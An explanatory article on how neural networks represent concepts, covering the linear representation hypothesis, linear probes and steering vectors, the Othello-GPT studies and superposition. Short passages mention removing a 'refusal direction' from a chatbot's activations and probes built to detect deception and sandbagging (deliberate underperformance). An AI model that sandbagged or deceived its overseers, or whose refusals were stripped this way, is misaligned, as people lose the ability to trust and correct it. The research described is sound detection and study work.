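# How neural networks represent concepts: probing, the linear representation hypothesis and superposition

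## Concepts as directions: the linear representation hypothesis

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The calculations are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, an activation typically holds several thousand numbers. Training adjusts the calculations until the network produces the right outputs. The activations encode what the model has detected about its input, such as that a sentence is French or that a film review is hostile, but no programmer chooses what each number means or how the numbers encode this information.

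The linear representation hypothesis is the best-known proposal about that format. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, although researchers disagree about the exact definition. A list of numbers describes a point in space, so two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and 4,000 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. According to the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in that space. When the text is French, for example, the activation shifts along the direction for French, and other features shift it along their own directions.

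In their 2024 call for papers, the organisers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers the inner workings of neural networks, asked whether the linear representation hypothesis is true. Andrew Lee and Ivan Arcuschin Moreno note in their proposal for a third workshop, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the second drew over 600 people at NeurIPS in 2025.

Most tests of the hypothesis use the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, so (2, 1) · (3, 4) = 6 + 4 = 10. A linear probe takes the dot product of an activation h with a list of weights w and adds a constant b. If w · h + b is above zero, the probe classifies the activation as "French", and otherwise as "not French". Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples without changing the network. Alain and Bengio used such probes on vision models in 2016.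 They found that features such as the presence of a cat or a dog became easier to extract in deeper layers, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026).

Researchers use a probe to read a network's activations without changing them. In an intervention, they change the activations while the network is running and check whether the output changes as predicted. The simplest intervention adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations to strengthen or weaken the representation of one concept.

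### Reading a concept and writing it

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions and represents two features. The first feature has the direction (1, 0) and the second has (0.6, 0.8). If an input has the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, the activation is

h = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

A probe can recover the first feature's value, 2, by taking the dot product of the activation (2.6, 0.8) with (1, −0.75). This vector's dot product with the first feature's direction, (1, 0), is 1, and its dot product with the second feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. It therefore returns 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 here and the correct value for any other mixture of the two features. Using the first feature's own direction as the probe would give 2.6, because the second feature's direction has a component of 0.6 along (1, 0). The exact probe for the second feature is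 (0, 1.25), which returns 1.

So the vector that writes a concept into an activation can differ from the vector that reads it out. The two share a direction only when the features lie at right angles. Adding the writing vector (1, 0) to h raises the first feature from 2 to 3 and leaves the second at 1. Adding the reading vector (1, −0.75) instead gives (3.6, 0.05), which raises the first feature to about 3.56 and lowers the second from 1 to about 0.06. An experimenter who used this perfect probe as a steering vector for the first concept would nearly erase the second by accident.

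### Several hypotheses under one name

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" with a version that has two parts. Decomposability means that researchers can describe an activation in terms of features that each make sense on their own. Linearity means that the activation is a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, in which each feature direction W is multiplied by the feature's value x. The network may need many nonlinear steps to compute those values, for example to tell French from Spanish, but the activation must still be a sum of this form.

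The hypothesis lacks a precise definition of "feature", and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that whether a representation counts as linear depends on that definition. They considered counting any function of the input, but this would admit oddities like "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties humans can understand, but this would exclude anything a network discovers before people do. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron (a single entry of the activation), a definition they called slightly circular.

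*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows why the choice of features matters, using small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of numbers. If the features are "contains a 2", "contains a 1" and "contains a 7", then the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 produce the same sum. Yet the trained networks made no mistakes, so their activations must preserve the order. A plain sum does work if the features are of the form "2 in first place", but then every combination of item and place needs its own direction, and Zhang and McCoy think there would be far too many combinations for the words and grammatical slots of a real language. Their alternative gives each item a vector and each place a vector, multiplies the two, and adds up the products, so the activation is still a sum but its terms have internal structure. When they replaced the networks'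 activations with ones built this way, the output was still right 99.97 per cent of the time.

The linear representation hypothesis has a weak and a strong version, which differ in how many features they claim are represented as directions. Lewis Smith (2024), a Google DeepMind researcher writing in his own name, distinguished the two in a post titled *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak version holds that some or many of the features networks use have directions, and the strong version holds that all of them do, or, as Smith allows, the vast majority. He judged the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, partly because knowledge need not be represented explicitly. For example, a chess program might move its knights correctly by combining many heuristics, with no direction that represents the rule. Researchers have since found counterexamples to the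 claim that all features are directions, such as the circle on which language models place the days of the week.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked what "linear" means in the first place. They found three usages in the literature:

- **Subspace.** The differences between matched pairs, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all lie along one line.
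- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept's value.
- **Intervention.** Adding a steering vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Their mathematics concerns the last step of a language model, where the final activation h determines the next word. Each word y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y) of its own, and the model gives that word a probability proportional to exp(h · γ(y)). Compare two words and the common factor cancels:

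log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the subspace version holds, the differences for all male–female pairs point in the same direction. That direction can then be used as a linear probe for gender on any final activation, without training, so the measurement version follows from the subspace version.

Intervening on a concept requires a second vector, called a steering vector. Park and colleagues prove that a steering vector that changes only gender must have a positive dot product with the reading vector for gender and a dot product of zero with the reading vector of every concept that can vary freely alongside it, such as English versus French. In the two-dimensional example, the writing vector (1, 0) likewise has a dot product of 1 with its own reading vector, (1, −0.75), and 0 with the other feature's reading vector, (0, 1.25).

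Park and colleagues link the two kinds of vector through what they call the causal inner product. It replaces the ordinary dot product u · v with u · Mv, where the matrix M is chosen so that the reading vectors of independent concepts are at right angles under this new product. Multiplying a reading vector by M gives the matching writing vector. In the example, M has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), so it sends (1, −0.75) to (1, 0) and (0, 1.25) to (0.6, 0.8). For a real model, Park and colleagues use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. They assume that whether a random word from the vocabulary is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leaves one free number per dimension in M, and they chose the simplest setting.

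They tried this on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between matched words lined up far better than the differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Steering also worked. The model originally ranked "king" as the most likely word after "Long live the", but adding enough of the male-to-female vector moved "queen" to first place and "king" out of the top five.

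The steering result adds limited evidence, because only a dot product separates the activation from the word scores at the last layer. Once the word differences line up, the steering vector is almost guaranteed to work. The right angles between independent concepts are also limited evidence, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) examined this work and a follow-up on categories and hierarchies, and concluded that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not.

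The method also requires concepts that can be expressed as pairs of single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pair, and that one pair can correspond to several concepts. Park and colleagues state that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers.

### How often the structure appears

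The oldest evidence comes from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier language programs assigned to each word. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". A standard test consists of many such puzzles ("a is to b as c is to what?") and measures how often the nearest word is the right one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, scored 75 per cent on an early test but below 30 per cent on BATS, a larger one with more kinds of relation. Even 30 per cent is far better than guessing from a whole vocabulary, but the drop suggests that the early tests favoured relations for which the arithmetic works.

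Modern language models show the same unevenness. Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear formula could replace the model's own computation for over 80 per cent of pairs of a country and its largest city, but for under 30 per cent of pairs of a star and its constellation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) looked for the reason in the training text.

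For each relation, such as musician and instrument, they used eight examples to approximate how the model turns a middle-layer activation for "Miles Davis" into the final activation that produces "trumpet". The approximation is Ws + b, where s is the middle-layer activation and W averages how sensitive the final activation is to small changes in s. They then used this formula to edit the activation for Miles Davis to try to make the model answer "guitar", and counted how often such edits succeeded. They also searched about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text to count how often the two terms of each pair appeared together.

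The success rate correlated more strongly with co-occurrence (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). It rose above 90 per cent once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for the model OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could follow the training of the OLMo models step by step, and in these models how early a relation reached its threshold made little difference.

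Stars were again an exception. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but the edits worked only 44 per cent of the time. A star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data just 21 times on average. The model had learned these facts and retrieved them in a way that a single linear map does not capture.

These findings are correlational, and models also answer common relations most accurately, so frequency may not be the cause of the linearity. The claim is also looser than the one Elhage and colleagues made, since a matrix that maps countries to capitals is not a single direction for a single feature. Still, the correlation is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use measurements of linearity, together with the model's confidence in its answers, to estimate how often a term like "The Beatles" occurred in the training text. About 70 per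 cent of their estimates were within a factor of ten.

### Why expect linearity, and in which layer?

Elhage and colleagues argue that linear representations suit the way networks compute, which is mostly by multiplying by weights and adding. A neuron that compares its input with a template responds more strongly the better the match, which already gives a graded value along a fixed direction. The next layer can read that value with one weighted sum, whereas a nonlinear representation would take several steps to decode. Separate directions may also help a network generalise beyond its training examples.

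*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof based on the training process. It models text as generated by hidden yes-or-no concepts. For example, the words "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establish royalty but not gender, and gender determines whether the next word is "king" or "queen". Suppose the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Then, by the log-odds formula above, h · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) equals h · (γ(woman) − γ(man)) for every such context, so the two differences must be parallel within the space spanned by the activations h from those contexts.

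Real text rarely meets that condition, which Jiang and colleagues call stringent. Their second result doesn't require it. In contexts that settle gender, the model should give the wrong word a probability near zero, so part of training is learning to separate male contexts from female ones. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reduces the error in small steps and moves toward the separating direction with the widest margin. That direction is the same for every word pair, so the differences between paired word vectors align in the limit of long training. The proof simplifies the error function and holds the context vectors fixed, training only the word vectors.

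Both results, like the theorems of Park and colleagues, concern only the final activation and the word vectors it is multiplied by. But Lee and colleagues show in their survey that probes and steering vectors for sentiment work best in the middle layers and become less effective toward the end. In a 28-layer model, Agarwal and colleagues found that layer 15 was the best place to probe and steer for traits such as refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Most of the known nonlinear representations come from the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones. Nobody has explained this mismatch. The argument from easy access would apply to every layer, but no theorem supports it.

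### A claim that nobody can refute

Lee and colleagues found only 5 papers up to the end of 2022 that used the term "linear representation hypothesis", and 612 by December 2025. In September 2026, they argued that most of this literature relies on the weak version, that some features are represented linearly, which no experiment can refute. If an experiment shows that the days of the week lie on a circle, a defender can reply that they were not among the "some features". Positive results are also hard to generalize. One study tests whether "king" becomes "queen", and another tests whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Both features are called gender, but finding a direction for one guarantees nothing about the other. Results may also not carry over to a new model, because its activations will be different.

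Their remedy is to fix the model, layer, feature and test data before making any claim. The claim can then be about formation or use. A claim about formation is true if some weights W and constant b exist for which Wh + b, where h is the layer's activation, predicts the feature on those data with an average error below a stated tolerance. A claim about use is true if a specified intervention on that activation produces the corresponding change in the model's output. A linear probe can settle only claims about formation, because an activation may contain information that doesn't affect the output.

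In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors encode their concepts. The test used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. If a steering vector encodes its concept, the directions that the autoencoder has learned for that concept should rank high in the breakdown. They reached the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. Taken alone, this recovery rate could mean either that steering vectors change behaviour by means other than the concept's own direction or that the autoencoder's directions are the wrong standard for comparison.

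On Lee and colleagues' view, the individual findings still hold, but each applies only to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are already stated that way. But a researcher who probes the middle of one model could not cite a theorem about the last layer of another as support.

However, Lee and colleagues are too quick to suggest that Park and colleagues' three versions of the hypothesis are linked at any layer. They argue that adding a vector v to h raises the reading h · v by exactly v · v. The algebra is right, but they use the same vector for reading and writing. In the two-dimensional example, using (1, 0) for both gives a reading of 2.6 when the true value is 2.

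### Probes and steering vectors are different objects

Yao, Li and Liu base their objection on that difference in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (September 2026). The coordinates inside a network are partly arbitrary, because for many layers one can stretch the activations and shrink the weights that receive them to match without changing the network's outputs.

Doubling the first coordinate in the example changes h to (5.2, 0.8) and the writing vector from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The reading vector must become (0.5, −0.75) so that its dot product with h is still 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. In general, if an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, a steering vector v becomes Av, while the weights w of a probe become the inverse transpose of A times w. This difference is easy to miss because a computer stores both vectors as lists of the same length. The cosine of the angle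 between them, a common measure of how similar two directions are, falls from 0.80 to 0.55 in this example, although the network's behaviour has not changed.

Researchers nonetheless compare probe weights with steering vectors by cosine similarity, and add probe weights to activations as if they were steering vectors. Yao and colleagues point out that both practices require choosing an inner product, which defines how lengths and angles are measured, and that most papers don't state their choice. Park and colleagues state theirs, the causal inner product, so critics such as Golechha and colleagues can dispute the geometry directly.

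Yao and colleagues use refusal as an example of a related slip. Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction governs whether a chatbot refuses a request. They computed one vector, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. When they added it to activations, its length mattered, since adding half the vector moves the activations half as far. When they instead removed the part of the activations that lay along the vector, only the line it lies on mattered. Yao and colleagues argue that a vector with a length and a line are different objects, and that "a single refusal direction" covers both, although neither experiment alone establishes that much. This slip differs from treating a probe as a steering vector, because both experiments act on the activations.

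Removing a feature also depends on how right angles are defined. Under the usual definition, removing the component of h = (2.6, 0.8) along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8). The exact reader then returns −0.6 for the first feature instead of 0.

This objection casts doubt on claims about angles and lengths, but not on the practical findings. Both interventions on refusal worked, and the idea that features add up along directions holds in any coordinates. Yao and colleagues agree that the geometry of a particular trained network is a fact about that network, but they say that anyone who wants to generalise from it must first show that the same geometry appears across separate training runs, which researchers rarely do.

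## What a probe shows: the case of Othello-GPT

Researchers who claim that a network represents a feature usually start with a probe that predicts the feature from the network's activations. From the probe's success they infer that the network represents the feature, and from that they infer that the network uses it to produce its output. Both inferences can fail, the first because the probe may have learned the task itself, with little help from the network, and the second because the information the probe reads may have no effect on the output. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) rank claims about a feature by strength and place those that a successful probe can support near the bottom. Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello, has become a standard test case for both inferences.

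### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined the first step on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes sorted English words into 45 parts of speech. They also invented a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

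A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was marginally more accurate on real parts of speech, but it can learn almost any list of tags, so we learn little about ELMo from its high score. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6 per cent and its score on real parts of speech by only 0.1 points.

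Selectivity can also change what we conclude about a layer. The linear probe reached 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on a version whose context layers had random weights. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had taught that layer nothing about grammar, but selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the random one. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe there must depend more on what the network has computed.

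Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task gives each word a single fixed tag, while real words are ambiguous ("run" can be a noun or a verb), so the task may be trivial and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the probes read activations from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is safest for comparing different probes on the same activations.

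Even a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden numbers through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. A wide enough random network computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth target.

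They suggest also predicting the activations from the features, to see how much of the activations' variation the features account for. The share was about 20 per cent in the random network and 99 per cent in a network trained to output the two numbers under a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty it was 78 per cent, although the probe scores were still perfect. Six pretrained vision models fell between the random network and the ideal case. A low share doesn't prove that a feature is missing, since a network that encodes it faithfully along a curve would also have a low share.

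### Does the network use what the probe reads?

To test the second step, researchers edit the activations and check whether the output changes. BERT, an older language model from Google, can fill the gap in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". It should prefer "locks" to "lock", because "boy" is singular. If an experimenter edits the activation at the gap to encode a plural subject and BERT switches to "lock", BERT was using the subject's grammatical number. This conclusion holds only if the edit changed that property fully and changed nothing else.

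In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well common methods meet these two conditions. Completeness (C) is how fully the edit changes the target property. Selectivity (S) is how well the edit spares another property, in this case the number of the nearer noun, "keys". Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense. The researchers measured both quantities with separate probes trained on other sentences. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low whenever either is low.

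In BERT's last layer, the best method was AlterRep, which pushed activations across a linear probe's boundary from singular to plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, giving a reliability of 0.83. INLP, which uses the same linear classifiers to delete the information about number, scored only 0.33 for completeness and 0.46 for reliability. Canby and colleagues suspect that deletion is the wrong operation, because every English subject is singular or plural, so the edited activation matches no possible sentence. No method did well in every layer. Non-linear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

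An intervention may therefore have no effect because the edit was poor, or have an effect because it changed a related property. The study covers two properties in one model. It also uses probes to judge the edits, so some of the doubts about the first step apply here too. Still, the more reliable edits generally changed BERT's answers more, as expected if BERT relies on the subject's number.

The probe's own direction can also be a poor choice for the edit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a family of directions in three language models and found that the best direction for reading a concept was never the best for changing it. The most effective steering directions lay closer to the difference between the average activations of the two classes. For truthfulness and sentiment, the mismatch appeared in 59 of 60 combinations across layers. The two-dimensional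 example illustrated the same difference between reading and writing vectors.

### Do probes hold up on new data?

A probe can also learn something narrower than its label. In *Context Matters*, Agarwal, Navani and Barez (2025) studied how far probes and steering vectors generalise. According to Lee and colleagues, the study tested six traits, including truthfulness, in Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA-2 13B.

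Attempts to detect truthfulness show how such a probe can go wrong. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes fail on simple negations, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. According to Marks and Tegmark, the probes may have found another feature that correlates with truth in the training data. For instance, a probe that had learned to detect whether words belong together would classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

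Probes for other features show similar losses. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for learners' language proficiency lost 37.9 per cent of their performance on new collections of texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that long documents and conversations with many turns also cause problems for probes.

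Some of these failures come from the probe rather than the network. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets. When they restricted a probe to a few of the main directions along which the training activations vary, it transferred nearly as well as a probe trained on the new data. The activations therefore contained a usable deception signal, but the unrestricted probe had relied on surface features of its training set. Finding the right directions without seeing the new data is harder. Yoo and Skapars had a language model pick them from example texts, which closed 78 per cent of the gap on a dataset about insider trading but only 25 per cent on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

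A probe's score can also fall because the input contains less information, even if the representation is no worse. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score achievable from simple facts about the input, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the whole input. Garg trained small networks to pool the results of simulated studies and probed them for the total weight of the evidence. On new data, which contained less information about that total, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 78 per cent of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 82 per cent after it.

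### A network that has only seen moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network with 512 numbers per activation to continue such lists. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, with each square written as an arbitrary symbol and no information about the board or the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible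 opening moves and removed from the training data every game that began with it, about a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4 to 23.1 per cent of squares, depending on the layer, which was little better than the 26.7 to 28.9 per cent for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer did far better, with error rates falling from 11.3 per cent in the first layer to 1.7 per cent in the seventh. On an untrained network, probes of this kind were still wrong on about 26 per cent of squares. The probes had evidently not learned the rules of Othello themselves, so most of the improvement came from what the trained network had learned.

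In the second step, Li and colleagues edited the internal board. They picked one square and adjusted the activation in small steps until the non-linear probe's output for it changed to the opposite colour. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore the original board. If the edited board had eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's eight most likely moves and counted both wrong and missing ones. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach. The second result is more telling because the network had never seen a game that led to such a position, so it could not have memorised the answer.

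Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear form and uses that representation. For a year, this looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

### From black and white to mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with new labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, so black discs count as "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. With the old labels, their linear probes scored 62.2 per cent at the earliest point and 74 to 75 per cent at every later one. With the new labels, they scored 90.9 per cent at the earliest point, 99 per cent by layer 4 and 99.6 per cent at layer 6.

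To see why, suppose a square holds a black disc from turn 21 to turn 24. The old label is "black" on all four turns, while the new label is "mine", "yours", "mine", "yours". Suppose the network stores the new label as a number m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on odd turns and −1 on even turns. The disc is black when m and t are equal, so the (m, t) pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean black, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean white.

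A linear probe for black would need w₁m + w₂t + b to be positive in both black cases and negative in both white ones. No such probe exists, because the two scores for black add up to 2b, as do the two for white, and 2b can't be both positive and negative. A non-linear probe with only two hidden neurons can compute |m + t|, which is 2 for black and 0 for white. The hidden layer in Li and colleagues' probes probably did this conversion.

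The same reasoning explains why the linear probes' accuracy levelled off where it did. In Li and colleagues' data about 53 per cent of squares are empty, and telling empty squares from occupied ones is easy, because a square is occupied once its move appears in the list. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues found about 75 per cent and Li and colleagues 77 to 80 per cent. The two papers disagree more about untrained networks, for which Nanda and colleagues report only about 35 per cent accuracy and Li and colleagues 71 to 73 per cent. The higher baseline is the more demanding comparison, since always answering "empty" would be right about 53 per cent of the time on Li and colleagues' data.

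The interventions by Nanda and colleagues are evidence that they had not simply tried labels until something fitted. They added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer, with no step-by-step search. Changing a disc's colour this way cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the non-linear edits (0.12). Erasing a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02, against 0.11 for the non-linear method. They also found parts of the network that attend only to every other move, as a network that tracks "mine" and "yours" would need. Later work supports the result. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4 per cent accuracy at layer 5 on 1,000 new games. In *MetaOthello* (2026), linear probes with these labels also worked on networks trained on several variants of the rules at once, though less well than on networks trained on one.

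So the linear probe's failure was evidence about the researchers' choice of feature as well as the network. Nanda and colleagues make the general point with an example from physics. If a network computing gravity stored the square of a distance, a researcher probing for distance would call the representation non-linear, while one probing for squared distance would call it linear.

### Is this a world model?

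A world model is an internal description of whatever produces the data, which in Othello is the board and the rules, rather than a long list of correlations between moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a network that tracks the state of its world. How far the evidence supports this depends on how much one requires of a world model.

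The most modest claim is that the network tracks the current position. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) raises the possibility that Nanda and colleagues' result was partly an effect of probing, and looks for evidence without probes. The researchers retrained several language models on Othello moves and tried to match the models' internal layout of the squares to the real board without labelled examples. The match was up to 99 per cent correct. This shows that the models learn where the squares lie in relation to one another, but not that they track who holds each square at a given moment, which the earlier probes measured.

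The edits are better evidence on that point. When Li et al. and Nanda et al. changed which player held a square on the internal board, the network's predictions switched almost entirely to moves that were legal on the edited board. That would be hard to explain if the network did not keep track of the position.

In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues traced how the network computes the board and found many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. They argued that the network has not learned the rules of Othello in a compact form. One of these local rules might be that if the player has just moved to A4, the opponent holds B4 and the player holds C4, then B4 changes hands. A programmer would write one general rule and apply it everywhere, but the network appears to have learned many local versions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*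 (2025) searches for such rules by fitting decision trees to individual neurons. The network can still have an accurate internal board, since it uses the local rules to work out the board.

The network also does not always rely on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, although they had expected it to work out the board first. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in these positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network combines the shortcut with the board.

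Vafa and colleagues set a stricter test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They reasoned that a network that relies on board positions should also use them when it learns new tasks. They trained Othello models further on small amounts of data for new tasks whose answers depend on the board, and checked whether the models treated two games alike when they led to the same position and differently when they did not. The models tended to treat different positions alike if those positions allowed the same next moves. They had been trained only to predict legal moves, so they had learned to generalise from the legal moves more than from the board.

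This result is compatible with the edits, because a network can use an accurate internal board for its original task and still fail to build on it when it learns another. The edits by Li and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues showed that the board affects the moves the network was trained to predict, while Vafa and colleagues asked what the network carries over to a new task.

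## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Othello-GPT's activations have 512 dimensions, more than enough for the 192 directions that represent its board, three for each of the 64 squares. By contrast, a language model's vocabulary alone contains more than 50,000 words and pieces of words, far more than its activations have dimensions. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer could represent only as many features as it has dimensions. Superposition is the proposal that networks represent more features than this by using directions that are not all at right angles to each other.

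*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. First, each feature's direction has a non-zero dot product with that of at least one other feature. Second, a single decoder, meaning any procedure that computes feature values from the activation, recovers every feature to a chosen accuracy, measured as the share of the feature's variance that the decoder explains. The earlier example with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) meets both conditions, although two dimensions had room for two features at right angles. With three features in two dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable.

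Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Shi and colleagues use a rotation to show the difference. Suppose a layer stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, so they are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere with each other.

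### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can learn superposition by itself. They invented the features, so they knew exactly what the network had to store. Each input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter activation h = Wx, where column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. It then tries to rebuild the list:

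x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number of features it stores depends on their sparsity. When all the features are usually present, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and does not store the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stores four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

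The ReLU makes this possible by removing the error from negative overlaps when only one feature is present. Without it, every overlap adds error, and the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. If one member of an opposite pair has the value 1, the other reads −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, 0. The pentagon is harder to decode because some of its overlaps are positive. A feature with value 1 gives readings of −0.81 for the two features farthest from it, which the ReLU removes, but +0.31 for its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 would bring the neighbours' readings to 0 but also cut the feature's own reading to 0.69. Longer direction vectors can restore that reading to 1, but values below 1 still come out too low.

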